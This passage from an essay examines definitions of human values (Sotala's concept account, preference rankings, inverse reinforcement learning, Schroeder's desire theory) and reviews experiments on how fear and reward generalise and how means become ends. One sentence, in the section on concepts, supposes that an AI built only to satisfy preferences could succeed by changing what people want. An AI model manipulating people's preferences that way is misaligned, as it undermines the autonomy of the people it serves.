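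Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it is difficult to prove a common scale doesn't exist, but they argue that many otherwise puzzling findings about choice become less surprising without one. This is suggestive, but people could also choose inconsistently because they use a common scale carelessly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, meaning they neither preferred one option nor found the two equally good. Their own example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

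The concept account may have the same problem. If both research and teaching carry affect, the university could apparently compare them on a common scale of how good each feels. However, Sotala allows that a person's values can contradict each other and need not produce a consistent ordering. Walasek and Brown also remark that there are many types of affect.

### Concepts without the reward history

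Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a definition that partly resembles Sotala's. They think the term "preference" is too uninformative because it can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgment, and none of these senses includes a reason. In their view, the reasons come from evaluative concepts such as beauty, health, helpfulness and honesty, which they call values.

In their model, a person evaluates the options separately under each relevant concept, weighs the evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The woman at the office might judge that objecting is fair but disloyal to her manager, and conclude that fairness matters more in this case. Her preference for objecting results from this process, and she may not have had it beforehand. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that interaction partly creates the preferences it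 seems to reveal. An AI system designed only to satisfy preferences could then succeed by changing what people want.

This model does better than a ranking on Sotala's tests because it allows for conflict and includes reasons that apply to new cases. It also leaves out past rewards, so someone could accept everything Sotala says about concepts and still reject his claim about where they come from.

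The model also raises a problem for the idea that concepts are regions in a space of similar cases. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action advanced it. Without this reasoning, two helpful acts may seem to have very little in common, such as opening a door for one person and holding it shut for another. A defender of the regions view can add "advances the other person's aim" as a dimension of the space, but constructing that dimension then takes much of the reasoning needed to understand helpfulness.

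### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. In the simplest version, the learner assumes that the person behaves perfectly and searches for a reward function R under which no other behaviour would have a higher expected total reward.

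Since nobody behaves perfectly, researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often. The most common formula makes the probability of a choice c proportional to

exp(β × E[U(c)])

where a higher β means more careful choosing. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in expected utility between them. The four-and-a-half-year-olds made the better choice 78% of the time, so their odds were 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5, and βΔ was about 1.27. If each sweet is worth 1 to them, then Δ is 3 and β is about 0.42. But if each sweet is worth 0.5 and β is about 0.84, the prediction is the same. The choices alone cannot distinguish children who love sweets and choose carelessly from children who like them less and choose more carefully.

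The formula also treats mistakes as random, when many are systematic. If a three-year-old points at the larger tray on nearly every turn, her choices look like a preference for two sweets rather than random mistakes.

Eren Sezener applied the inverse approach to human values in 2015. In Sotala's summary, Sezener models a person as an agent that acts to maximise a sum of rewards, and identifies the person's values with the program that generates those rewards. The value learner compares every possible program by how well it explains what the person does. It favours simpler programs by using Ray Solomonoff's rule, which halves a program's initial probability for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry out the full calculation, although approximations may be possible.

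Sotala calls this a step forward but objects that it puts everything interesting inside the reward function. A single reward for each observation seems to rule out inner conflict, and he sees no obvious way for the model to extend existing values to new cases unless the inferred function happens to generalise as a person would. In the blog post he also objected that the reward function never changes, but in the 2016 paper he acknowledged that a program could give different rewards for the same observation at different times. It would still be difficult to find the right program among so many.

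The two definitions also give different accounts of the girl who shared her toys. If the reward-generating program in her head responds to praise, then on Sezener's definition she values praise, and sharing is only a way to get it. On Sotala's definition, she can come to value sharing itself. Sezener could reach the same answer by supposing that the girl's program now rewards sharing directly, but then the definition needs a theory of how that program changed.

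### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour is not enough to determine their reward function. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π.

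Consider a child who always points at the five sweets and so always receives two. Her behaviour fits all of these descriptions:

- She wants five sweets but cannot stop herself pointing at the tray she wants.
- She wants two sweets and chooses perfectly.
- She wants five sweets and always picks whatever she thinks is worst.
- She wants nothing at all, and pointing at the larger tray is a reflex.

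The general proof is that any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour, so every reward function fits that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two older problems. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour the same, which is harmless because the order of preference also stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the learner can watch someone behave optimally in enough different environments, but this does not necessarily help when the person's degree of rationality is also unknown.

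One might hope to exclude the strange descriptions by choosing the simplest, as Sezener's learner would. This doesn't work either. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A person who wants the exact opposite and gets everything backwards therefore behaves identically, and describing them takes only two extra minus signs. Some descriptions that nobody would believe are among the simplest of all, such as one in which the person wants nothing. These results assume that length is measured in a reasonable programming language.

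Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the descriptions people would consider sensible are more complicated, because they have to specify each bias precisely. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after looking at the last digits of their social security numbers, and these irrelevant digits seem to affect them more when they are buying chocolate than wine. Since people do agree to some extent about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone.

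Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, that people make good use of limited time and mental capacity. A three-year-old who points at the sweets she wants would then be using a habit that usually works and takes little effort, while a child who always picks the worst option would be very hard to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas but thought they looked extremely difficult to put into practice. They also thought that explaining biases as optimal for ancestral surroundings would wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

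Sotala's definition counts a person's feelings about a concept, as well as their behaviour, as evidence of what they value. If the child is upset whenever the monkey gets the five sweets, that is a reason to think she wanted them. But someone still has to decide that being upset shows what she values while pointing does not. Sotala's choice of liking over wanting is a normative assumption of this kind, though he states it openly in his definition.

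### Desires as representations of reward

Some philosophers define desire by reward. Timothy Schroeder did so in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and later defended the view with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). People who desire something usually try to get it, feel pleased if they seem to have got it, and find it rewarding. Most philosophers have treated the tendency to act as the essence of desire, and some have chosen pleasure. Schroeder chooses reward, and regards action and pleasure as its normal effects.

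He uses "reward" in a technical sense. Something is a reward for a creature if representing it tends to help produce the signal that drives reinforcement learning, which in people he takes to be a release of dopamine. If the woman desires that promotions go to those who deserve them, then on this theory the thought that a deserving candidate has been promoted helps produce the learning signal. She desires the fair promotion, and doesn't have to want the signal or even know about it.

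Schroeder defines a desire by what a representation does now, while Sotala defines a value by the past rewards that formed it. A desire suddenly caused by a blow to the head would count as a desire under Schroeder's definition, but not as a value under Sotala's, because it would have no reward history.

Critics object that learning seems inessential to desire. Imagine a mother who loses the ability to learn from reward but still seeks her children's company and is delighted when they visit. She seems to desire their company, but Schroeder's theory apparently implies that she cannot, because she no longer learns from reward. The reply is that his theory is about what desire actually is, not what people can imagine. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and imagining a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else does not refute them. Likewise, if one reward system underlies the pursuit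 and pleasure that people associate with desire, then desire is that system, and the mother has only something similar.

The reply is only as strong as the evidence for that single system. The rats that lost their dopamine stopped seeking food but still seemed to enjoy sweet tastes, which makes it harder to treat one dopamine signal as the source of both pursuit and pleasure.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify a gap in accounts of motivation that use only beliefs and desires. If someone desires to be honest, such an account does not explain what she takes honesty to be, yet she can't act on the desire without applying her concept of honesty. Schroeder's definition mentions a capacity to represent what is desired, but without explaining it. Sotala at least tries to explain how such a concept forms.

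Desires and values may also have different kinds of objects. Aronowitz imagines a woman, Masha, who cooks dinner for her sister. Masha can desire an action, such as cooking the dinner, or a state of affairs, such as her sister being happy, but she also values her sister, who is neither. Schroeder would have to express this as a collection of desires about the sister. Sotala can say that Masha's concept of her sister carries affect. That description is closer to how people talk, but it leaves unclear what Masha would count as success. Aronowitz also locates values in how a person divides up her options when she plans. Shard theory, a more recent relative of the concept account, replaces the single reward function with many drives formed by past rewards.

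| | Preferences | Learned reward function | Desires (Schroeder) | Concept account (Sotala) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a value is | A ranking of outcomes, summarised by a utility function | The program that generates a person's rewards | A representation that helps produce the brain's learning signal | A concept that abstracts over rewarded situations and that the person values for its own sake |
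| Where it is located | In choices, and not necessarily in the mind | In a mechanism that an observer infers from behaviour | In the link between a representation and the reward system | In concepts and the affect attached to them |
| Whether it can change | Yes, but the theory does not explain how | Yes, if the program allows it | Yes, if the link forms or breaks | Yes, as rewards and affect change, though some values are supposed to outlast their rewards |
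| How it reaches new cases | It does not, unless the ranking already includes them | By whatever rule the program contains, which behaviour cannot reveal | When the person represents the new case as what she desires | When the new case falls under the concept |

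## Does value spread to unrewarded cases that fall under the same concept?

A preference ranking gives no guidance on cases that nobody has ranked, but Sotala's definition is supposed to. It predicts that if the girl's parents praised her for sharing toys, and she formed a concept of fairness from those occasions, it will bother her when a stranger pushes into a queue. This should happen even though queuing looks nothing like sharing toys and she has never been rewarded or punished in a queue.

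The queue might also gain value without any concept. The scene could happen to look like one in which her parents praised her. Or a memory could link queuing with praise, for example if her mother once praised her while they were queuing for ice cream. Experiments favour the concept account only to the extent that they rule out these other explanations.

### From some animals to others

Most experiments on this question use electric shocks. Researchers pair pictures from one category with shocks, then test whether people fear new pictures from the same category. *Words putting pain in motion*, a study of fear of pain, describes an earlier experiment that used tools as the category. After some tools had been paired with a painful shock, people also feared other tools that had not been.

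In *Bitten by the Dog, Afraid of the Hedgehog*, Zaman, Wester and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful version, fixing their sample size and main analyses in advance. They showed 74 adults black-and-white pictures of birds and mammals. For some participants only birds came with shocks, and for others only mammals did, so a general dislike of bats could not explain the results. The shock was annoying but not painful. Each of three animals from the dangerous category appeared three times, twice with a shock. Participants then saw three new animals from that category and three from the safe one. The researchers gave no more shocks but did not tell participants this.

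Participants rated how strongly they expected a shock from each picture, on a scale from 0 to 100. They expected it more from new members of the dangerous category than from new members of the safe one (F(1,72) = 18.09, p < 0.001). Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and is a rough sign of arousal, was also measured on the palm. It was higher for the dangerous animals during training, but did not differ reliably between the categories for the new animals.

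This is a problem for Sotala because he suggests that the value function is stored at least partly in affect. A participant might give a seal a high rating without feeling anything about seals, simply by reasoning that the earlier shocks came with mammals and a seal is a mammal. Skin conductance is a closer measure of feeling than the ratings are, and the skin conductance response did not spread. It is still an imperfect measure of affect, since pleasant excitement also raises it and small responses are easy to miss.

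### Typical and untypical cases

If value attaches to a concept, its spread should depend on how the concept is organised. People who learn that sparrows have some property tend to conclude that other birds have it too, but they generalise less when they learn the same thing about penguins, which are less typical birds. Dunsmoor and Murphy (2014), in *Stimulus Typicality Determines How Broadly Fear Is Generalized*, reported the same pattern for fear. Fear spread more readily from typical animals to untypical ones than the reverse, although the pictures shared as many features in both conditions. This suggests that people had learned something about the category and not just about particular pictures.

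Later experiments have not confirmed the pattern. Zaman and colleagues compare their own results with those of the 2014 study and a 2021 experiment by Wong and Beckers:

| | Participants | Expectation of shock | Skin conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunsmoor and Murphy | 37 | No asymmetry | Fear spread further from typical animals |
| Wong and Beckers | 96 | Fear spread further from typical animals, but only in people with low anxiety | No asymmetry |
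| Zaman and colleagues | 74 | No asymmetry | No asymmetry |

The effect in the 2014 study was large, but it was close to zero when Zaman and colleagues reanalysed the skin conductance data from all of Wong and Beckers's participants. Their own ratings are only weak evidence against an asymmetry, since the data were about twice as likely without the effect as with it. In *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization*, Kesim, Pittig and Wong report the opposite pattern for precautions against an expected harm. Training with atypical examples made these precautions spread more widely, though the cost of taking them was hypothetical.

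The concept account doesn't need the asymmetry. If similarity is distance in a conceptual space, the distance between a penguin and a sparrow is the same in both directions, so distance alone would not produce an asymmetry. Two other results from Zaman and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the account.

The researchers asked participants how typical each animal was of its category, and the answers varied considerably. On the concept account, a person's values depend on her own concepts, so her own ratings should have predicted her fear better than the group's average ratings did, but they predicted it slightly worse. The researchers point out that a single typicality score leaves out most of what a person knows about an animal, so this result may be due to the measure.

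Participants also expected shocks less from the more typical of the new animals. This could make sense for people who had learned from emus and penguins, since a sparrow is quite unlike either. But people who had learned from sparrows and pigeons should have been most wary of the new birds most like those, and they were not. Zaman and colleagues suggest that participants may have quickly learned that the typical animals were safe. The experiments show that people use categories to predict shocks, but leave it unclear whether the internal structure of a category matters.

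### Figures with nothing in common

Birds look somewhat alike, so fear might spread from one to another because of their beaks and wings. Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction within a Novel Arbitrary Stimulus Category*, avoided this problem by creating two categories of four abstract figures each. They used a matching task. In such a task, one figure appears on a screen, followed by several others, and the participant picks the one that belongs with the first. The screen then shows "Correct" or "Wrong". Since the rule is arbitrary, participants can only learn which figures go together by trial and error.

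The researchers then paired one figure with a shock. Fear spread to the other figures in its category, as measured by both ratings and skin conductance. So fear can spread between figures that don't look alike, and under some conditions a bodily response can spread along with the expectation of a shock.

However, participants had already seen all of these figures while learning the categories, so the unshocked figures were familiar, and practice had linked them to the shocked one. In the experiment with animals, the test pictures were new but looked something like the old ones. The girl's queue is both new and different in appearance. The experiment with tools may come closest to it, because a hammer and a pair of pliers mainly have their use in common.

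Vervoort and colleagues also tried to remove the fear. When they repeatedly showed the figure that had been paired with a shock, now without the shock, fear of it and of the other figures in its category fell. Showing one of the other figures without a shock did not reduce fear of the original figure. The fear that had spread therefore seems to have depended on the original link with the shock, which bears on whether a value can outlast its rewards.

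### Value without a concept

Memory can spread value between things that share no concept at all. Wimmer and Shohamy (2012), in *Preference by Association*, demonstrated this with money. Bownds (2012), in *Mechanism of unconscious internal bias in our choices*, describes the three parts of their experiment:

1. Participants saw pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was a face, a scene or a body part, and the other was a circle image. They were looking out for upside-down pictures and had no reason to memorise the pairs.
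2. The circles then appeared on their own. Half of them came with money and the other half did not.
3. Participants chose between pairs of pictures, for a possible win that they would learn about only at the end. Some choices were between two faces, scenes or body parts, none of which had ever come with money.

People tended to choose the picture whose circle had brought money. Brain scans suggested how this happened. In participants who later showed the bias, seeing a circle during the second part also activated the visual area that responds to the kind of picture, such as faces, that had been paired with it. Activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, also predicted the bias.

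The simple learning rule that described the girl's sharing cannot produce this result. The circle was worth nothing when participants saw it paired with the face, so the face gained no value then. The face did not appear when the circle later brought money, so the rule would not have updated the face's value. But if the circle reminded participants of the face, value could have passed back to that memory, just as it passed back from the praise to the moment when the friend reached for the toy. The brain scans can be read this way, so perhaps people update their estimates for things they remember as well as for things in front of them.

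The finding helps explain how something unrewarded can gain value, but it makes the evidence for concepts harder to interpret, because a face and a circle don't fall under any useful concept. The procedure also works on animals that are unlikely to have abstract values. According to *Dorsal hippocampus mediates light–tone associations in male mice*, if animals experience two neutral stimuli together, such as a light and a tone, and one is then paired with a reward or punishment, they will later seek or avoid the other.

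In people, this spread can look more like prejudice than a value. *Guilt by association and honor by association* (Molet, Stagner and colleagues, 2012) found that people may judge two individuals alike because of an indirect association between them. Medical Xpress (2012), reporting on Wimmer and Shohamy's experiment, suggests that racism could arise from unconscious associations of this kind. If the woman at the office came to dislike everyone who eats lunch with the manager's nephew, her dislike would not be part of her concern for fairness.

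Sotala's definition doesn't clearly separate value that spreads through a shared concept from value that spreads through association. It covers concepts "and the situations associated with them", so spread by association alone also seems to confirm it, which makes the prediction easy to satisfy. To support the more interesting claim about concepts, an experiment has to show that value reaches cases that fall under the concept but not other things that people merely remember alongside them.

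Liashenko, Dizaji and colleagues (2020), in *Memory guidance of value-based decision making at an abstract level of representation*, partly connect the two kinds of research. They also found that reward spreads along learned associations, in this case between faces, and they asked how closely a memory must resemble the present situation to guide a choice. But a recognisable face is much narrower than a concept like friendship.

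### How reward changes the grouping

In the experiments described so far, the categories were fixed before the rewards or shocks began. Sotala also claims that rewards help determine which concepts people form. His evidence was how DeepMind's Atari program grouped screens by expected score. In 2016 he called the year-old program possibly the most sophisticated general-purpose AI in existence. It used the same learning method for every game and played at about the level of a professional games tester.

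Suppose screens are close together because they have similar values. The program can then infer a new screen's value from its position only if something other than its value determines that position. In practice, the program has to work from what is on the screen, using features that predicted the score in the past. The prediction therefore depends on how a learner discovers which features to use, which the finding does not explain.

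Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, studied this in people. Their 33 participants had to learn which of two fruits various cartoon characters preferred. The characters resembled Pac-Man and differed in colour, mouth direction and stripe orientation. Each feature had two versions, so there were eight possible characters. In every round only two of the features affected the preference, so a participant who knew which feature to ignore needed to learn about only four kinds of character. The researchers told participants that one feature was irrelevant, but not which one.

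Value spreads between cases when people ignore a feature that doesn't matter. If stripes are irrelevant, a green character facing left with horizontal stripes and one with vertical stripes count as the same case, so feedback about one also applies to the other. The researchers compared two reinforcement learning models, one that learned about all eight characters separately and one that sorted them into the correct four groups. The grouping model fit better in 212 of 449 rounds (47%). Participants who relied more on grouping also learned faster, and participants used grouping more as they gained experience.

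A second experiment tested whether value causes people to group cases this way. The researchers used brain scanning to reward brain activity that represented a particular feature. Participants then made decisions that relied on an abstraction involving that feature. This is better evidence for Sotala than the Atari program, because it concerns people and the researchers manipulated the reward. It supports his claim that reward affects which distinctions people make. However, the abstraction was only a rule for a short game, and the main analysis excluded participants who failed to learn the rule in three or more rounds.

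### From shocks to friendship

The training in Zaman and colleagues' experiment lasted about eight minutes, with 18 pictures shown for six seconds each and 20 seconds between them. People acquire a concern for honesty over years, from parents, friends, stories and their own mistakes. A result from training with shocks might carry over to a concern learned this way, but the difference in time is not the only reason to doubt it.

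One limitation is that nearly all the evidence about categories concerns fear. Fearing too many things is often safer than fearing too few, whereas treating too many things as rewarding can waste a lot of effort. Fear may therefore spread more widely than attachment to friendship or fairness. The experiments with money do involve rewards, but they mostly test associations rather than categories.

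Participants also had no reason to care about the categories themselves. A person who expects a shock when she sees a seal regards the seal as a warning, and once the electrodes are off, she can go back to her earlier view of seals. The woman at the office objects to favouritism itself, not because she takes it as a sign that something unpleasant is about to happen to her.

Fears outside the laboratory last longer and spread further. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* gives the example of someone who is trapped in a lift and later becomes afraid of aeroplanes and crowds. These don't look alike, but presumably all are hard to get out of, which is much closer to the kind of concept Sotala has in mind. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Typical Items Facilitate Fear Learning, Atypical Items Don't*, Dunsmoor and Murphy make a similar connection to combat veterans who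 fear things related to the war zone where they fought. But clinicians meet such patients only after the fear has spread, so they cannot easily tell whether it spread through a concept, a memory or a general rise in anxiety.

### A closer test

A better experiment would start with a concept that participants do not already value. Fairness is unsuitable because any child old enough to take part has heard about it for years. Researchers could instead invent a custom for an imaginary village, such as leaving things ready for the next person, and have children play there every week for several months. They would praise one group for following the custom, for example by refilling a water jug or putting the lid back on the paint. They would give another group the same amount of praise for acts that have nothing in common.

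The researchers would then introduce acts that nobody had praised. Leaving a gate open for a neighbour with a cart and closing it for a neighbour with sheep both follow the custom, although the movements are opposite. Refilling the jug with dirty water looks like an act that earned praise, but it breaks the custom. If value has attached to the concept, the first group should favour both ways of handling the gate and dislike the dirty water. If value spreads by appearance, they should approve of the dirty water. The researchers could also include an irrelevant act that had often happened just before the praise, such as ringing a bell, to check whether association alone gives an act value.

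Measuring value by asking the children whether they expect praise would have the same weakness as the shock ratings. Instead, the researchers could tell the children that the praise is over, then see whether they give up a sticker to leave the gate right for a neighbour when nobody is watching. They could also ask how the children feel about it, and test them again a year later.

They could also vary the range of acts they praise. *We have nothing to fear but everything* describes a similar experiment on fear. One group received shocks with bananas and another received them with various fruits, but neither received them with vegetables. People learning ordinary concepts tend to generalise only as far as the narrowest category that fits the examples. If values work the same way, children praised only for the jug might come to care only about full jugs.

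## How can something first valued for its rewards come to be valued for its own sake?

Under the simple learning rule, the girl's estimate for sharing halves each time she shares without praise, so it falls from 10 to about 0.01 after ten times. Psychologists call this "extinction". Slower learning only delays it. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the estimate halves after 69 times and falls to 0.1 after about 460, and most adults have had far more than 460 chances to be fair.

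Under the equation, the girl's estimate will keep falling unless she stops correcting it or something other than praise keeps the reward close to 10. If she stops correcting it, the estimate is out of date, and she still values sharing only as a means. If something else keeps the reward close to 10, sharing could become an end, depending on what supplies the reward.

### Money and virtue

The idea that a means can become an end is much older than the equation. John Gay, an English clergyman, argued in 1731 that people first pursue things because they lead to happiness, then forget the connection and pursue them for their own sake. In 1749 David Hartley, a physician, based a whole theory of psychology on this kind of association.

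The best-known account comes from Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why some people want to be virtuous even when it does them no good. He compared virtue with money, which people at first want only for what it buys. Some people come to want to have money more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys decline. Mill concluded that money has become part of these people's happiness, and that virtue can become part of a person's happiness in the same way, through long association with pleasure and with protection from pain.

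In terms of the equation, Mill's account keeps the reward above zero. He thought that people who love virtue for itself take pleasure in being virtuous, or feel pain when they fall short, or both. If this pleasure has grown to 10 by the time the praise ends, the estimate settles at 10. But the pleasure came from association with other pleasures, and Mill doesn't explain why it should last once they are gone. The example of the miser doesn't explain this either, because his money can still buy things. A better test would be whether he still loved his banknotes after the government withdrew them from circulation.

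Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and critics have also objected that a chest of coins can't be part of a feeling. A defender can reply that Mill meant the pleasure of owning the coins is part of happiness. That is more plausible, but then the coins are again a means of producing that pleasure.

Mill also says that a person may keep pursuing something out of habit long after they have stopped desiring or enjoying it. He thought such habits useful, because other people need to be able to rely on a person's honesty, but he denied that being in the habit of pursuing something is a reason to think it good in itself. If the woman at the office objects to favouritism only because she always has, she doesn't value fairness for its own sake in Mill's sense.

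### Allport's independent motives

The psychologist Gordon Allport turned the idea into a general theory of personality. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) argues that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, much as a tree no longer depends on its seed. One example is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea after becoming a rich banker. Another is a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the neighbours and the law, but comes to love him. She remains devoted even when he becomes a criminal who drains her savings and the neighbours blame her for indulging him.

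Such cases are familiar, but other rewards may have replaced the old ones. The banker, for example, may miss the company of a crew. Behaviourists of Allport's time proposed instead that forgotten cues keep setting off old responses. A man who has always fished in fine June weather may want to go fishing whenever the thermometer in his city home shows the same temperature. Allport thought this account relied too much on chance and couldn't explain why people persist despite obstacles.

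Allport's experimental evidence concerns behaviour more than value. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often still performed it when full. In another study, a researcher twice coated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, and the rats cleaned their ears more than other rats did. They were still doing so a month after the experiment began, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. This is weak evidence that the rats had come to value clean ears. Allport also cites factory workers who kept up a faster pace after their employers withdrew the bonuses that had produced it. This could be habit too, or the workers may have been afraid to slow down.

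William McDougall, who traced all motives to a few inborn instincts, raised a good objection to an earlier version of the theory. He argued that if means turn into ends through use, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives. But people have been walking and dressing all their lives, and they mostly do both to get something else done.

Allport replied that a skill motivates a person only while it is unfinished. A child learning to dress does it for fun, and a new driver is eager to drive, but both lose interest once the skill is automatic. Lasting interests persist because nobody ever completes them. A scientist always has another problem, and a craftsman's work is never perfect. This explanation fits craft and scholarship well but honesty less well, since a person can go for weeks without any unfinished business about honesty and care about it as much as ever. Fairness is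 also a poor fit, because there can always be another unfair promotion without the woman's skill in being fair being unfinished.

### Rats that work for a light

Allport had no good way to test whether a former means had become an end. Later experimenters tested this with conditioned reinforcers. If a light regularly comes on before food, a rat will later press a lever that only turns on the light. The rat may press only because it hopes for food, so the experimenters first make the food unappealing and then see whether the rat still presses.

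Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) reported in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement* that the rats do keep pressing. Burke, Franz and colleagues repeated the test with flavoured sugar pellets in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. After the rats had learned that a cue predicted the pellets, some ate the pellets and were then injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Others received the same injections but ate the pellets on different days. The first group stopped eating the pellets. The researchers then removed the food cup and gave the rats two levers or chains. One turned on the food cue for a second, and the other a control cue.

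The rats worked more for the food cue (F(1,26) = 4.5, p = 0.043), and spoiling the pellets made no significant difference. The paper lists only 11 rats for this part, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. In a second experiment, Burke and colleagues trained rats so that a cue brought one flavour to mind without the general good feeling that food cues usually acquire, and the rats worked just as hard for this cue. So a cue can attract a rat because it feels good or because it brings a specific food to mind. The first reason is closer to Sotala's idea that value is stored as affect.

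Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, defines an end as any outcome to which the reward function gives a number other than 0. Chocolate might get 10, for example, and the fridge that holds it 0. The rats in these experiments still worked for the light when the food was spoiled. From this, Rigoli draws the strong conclusion that the light had gained a number of its own, so conditioned reinforcement can change the reward function.

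But a plain value function predicts the same result. The rats fell ill after eating in their home cages, where the light was absent, so they never saw it followed by food they disliked. Nothing had corrected the light's estimated value, so it would still be 10 on the first day of the test, even if the light had only ever been a predictor of food.

Rigoli agrees that the light's value began as a stored estimate of this kind, but argues that the estimate then enters the reward function. He considers the objection that a reward function, by definition, cannot contain stored estimates, but finds it too strict. The disagreement is not only about definitions, because a stored estimate should fade if the light keeps coming on without food, whereas a value in the reward function need not. According to Rigoli's own review, conditioned reinforcers do gradually stop motivating choices when the original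 reward no longer follows. On present evidence, the rats' behaviour looks more like the result of an out-of-date estimate than a sign that they value the light for its own sake.

An experiment with two cues gives Rigoli a better case. The psychologist Robert Rescorla taught rats that a light predicted food. Then, without giving any food, he taught them that a tone predicted the light. When he spoiled the food, the rats stopped responding to the light but continued to respond to the tone. Similarly, in an experiment with shocks, rats still feared the second cue after Rescorla and a colleague had extinguished their fear of the first. If human values work like this, they might become more secure as they get further from the original rewards. However, these experiments measured responses such as fear, and nobody has yet tested whether rats would work to hear the tone after the food was spoiled.

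Extinction may also be less final than the equation implies. An extinguished response often returns when the animal meets the cue in a different cage, or after some time has passed. If the woman learned to value fairness at home and it brought her nothing at work, she might lose interest in it at work but still care about it elsewhere. Rigoli thinks something like this could happen to acquired ends, but notes that no one has studied it systematically. Surveys show that people acquire most of their ethical values when young and largely keep them, but this fits almost any theory of why values last.

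Rigoli argues that evolution produced animals that pursue cues instead of what the cues predict because planning takes a lot of effort. A chess player cannot trace every line of play to its end, and an ancestor out hunting probably couldn't plan that thoroughly either. If money leads to good things almost everywhere, pursuing money saves the effort of working out what it will lead to each time. This explains why a shortcut would be useful, but a sensible shortcut would also let the animal drop the cue when it stopped predicting rewards.

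Lights and tones are also far simpler than fairness. Rigoli describes a person who has learned, through other people's approval, to like attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying her parents. Her brain might infer that these all involve respect for tradition, and she might then pursue that in new situations. Rigoli calls this proposal speculative. It is close to Sotala's account of how concepts become values.

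### Learning to like

Rigoli explains wanting because he is interested in decisions. Sotala tied values to liking instead, so research on learned liking matters more to his definition. In studies of evaluative conditioning, people see a neutral item, such as an unfamiliar face, together with something pleasant or unpleasant, and then rate how much they like the item. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues combined 214 such studies in 2010 and found an average effect of d = 0.52, about half a standard deviation.

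Hofmann and colleagues found that learned liking was weaker after people had seen the item repeatedly on its own, though some researchers had thought such liking was immune to extinction. It still tends to be harder to extinguish than an expectation. A plausible reason is that someone who expects a shock finds out she is wrong when no shock comes, while someone who merely likes a face has made no prediction that could fail. If the girl's liking for sharing works this way, she has little reason to revise it when the praise ends. However, the studies usually last an hour or less, and liking a face slightly more is very different from being willing to lose out for the sake of fairness.

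### Copying other people's ends

People also seem to start wanting things because they see others trying to get them. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning, and it needs no reward.

It is hard to show that someone has come to value a thing for its own sake, because people who copy a choice may only be learning how to get something they already want. In one study, participants were more likely to choose a picture after watching someone else choose it, but the pictures led to money, so the other person's choice was useful information. Rigoli considers an experiment with plastic discs the best evidence. At first, giving children aged three to five a disc for each correct answer in a task did not improve their performance. After they watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children were doing, the discs did improve their performance.

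The children had never exchanged the discs for anything, so Rigoli concludes that they had come to value the discs for their own sake. But the children could still have guessed that the discs were useful, or wanted them so as not to be left out. The conclusion would be safer if the children had still wanted the discs after being told they were worthless, or after the other children had lost interest.

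Rigoli and Lennon (2025) apply both mechanisms to whole societies in *Cultural Incentive Learning*. A French serf in the Middle Ages who disobeyed his lord could expect punishment, which might teach him to value obedience for its own sake. He also saw other serfs obeying. If the lord lost his power, new rewards would start to change the serfs' values, but imitation would slow the change. People are more likely to imitate those who resemble them, are skilled or have high status, and children particularly imitate people who intend to teach them.

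If this is right, a value could outlast its rewards in a community because people keep renewing it in one another, even if it would fade in someone living alone. The woman might go on caring about fairness because her friends do. Rigoli and Lennon use the serf as an illustration, and their list of what he valued is hypothetical. Imitation also fits awkwardly with Sotala's account, since a value that someone has simply copied does not abstract over her own rewards.

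### An internal caregiver

A more exact proposal for stopping extinction is that the child learns to predict her parents' approval and then rewards herself accordingly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) tested this in a simulation in *Value Internalization*. Their learner had to reach a green square on a 25-square grid with three obstacles. It lost 0.045 for each step forward, and its only positive reward was the 0.4 that a simulated caregiver gave it whenever it reached the green square.

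Ignoring the discount, a trip of four steps was therefore worth

0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22

After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left. The same trip was now worth −0.18, and an ordinary learner soon stopped reaching the square.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second network, which they trained on the caregiver's past rewards to predict how much the caregiver would give for any action in any situation. When the caregiver was absent, the learner received the network's prediction as its reward. The complete formula is

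U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ the predicted one. P is 1 if the caregiver is present and 0 if not. The trip was again worth about 0.22, and the learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

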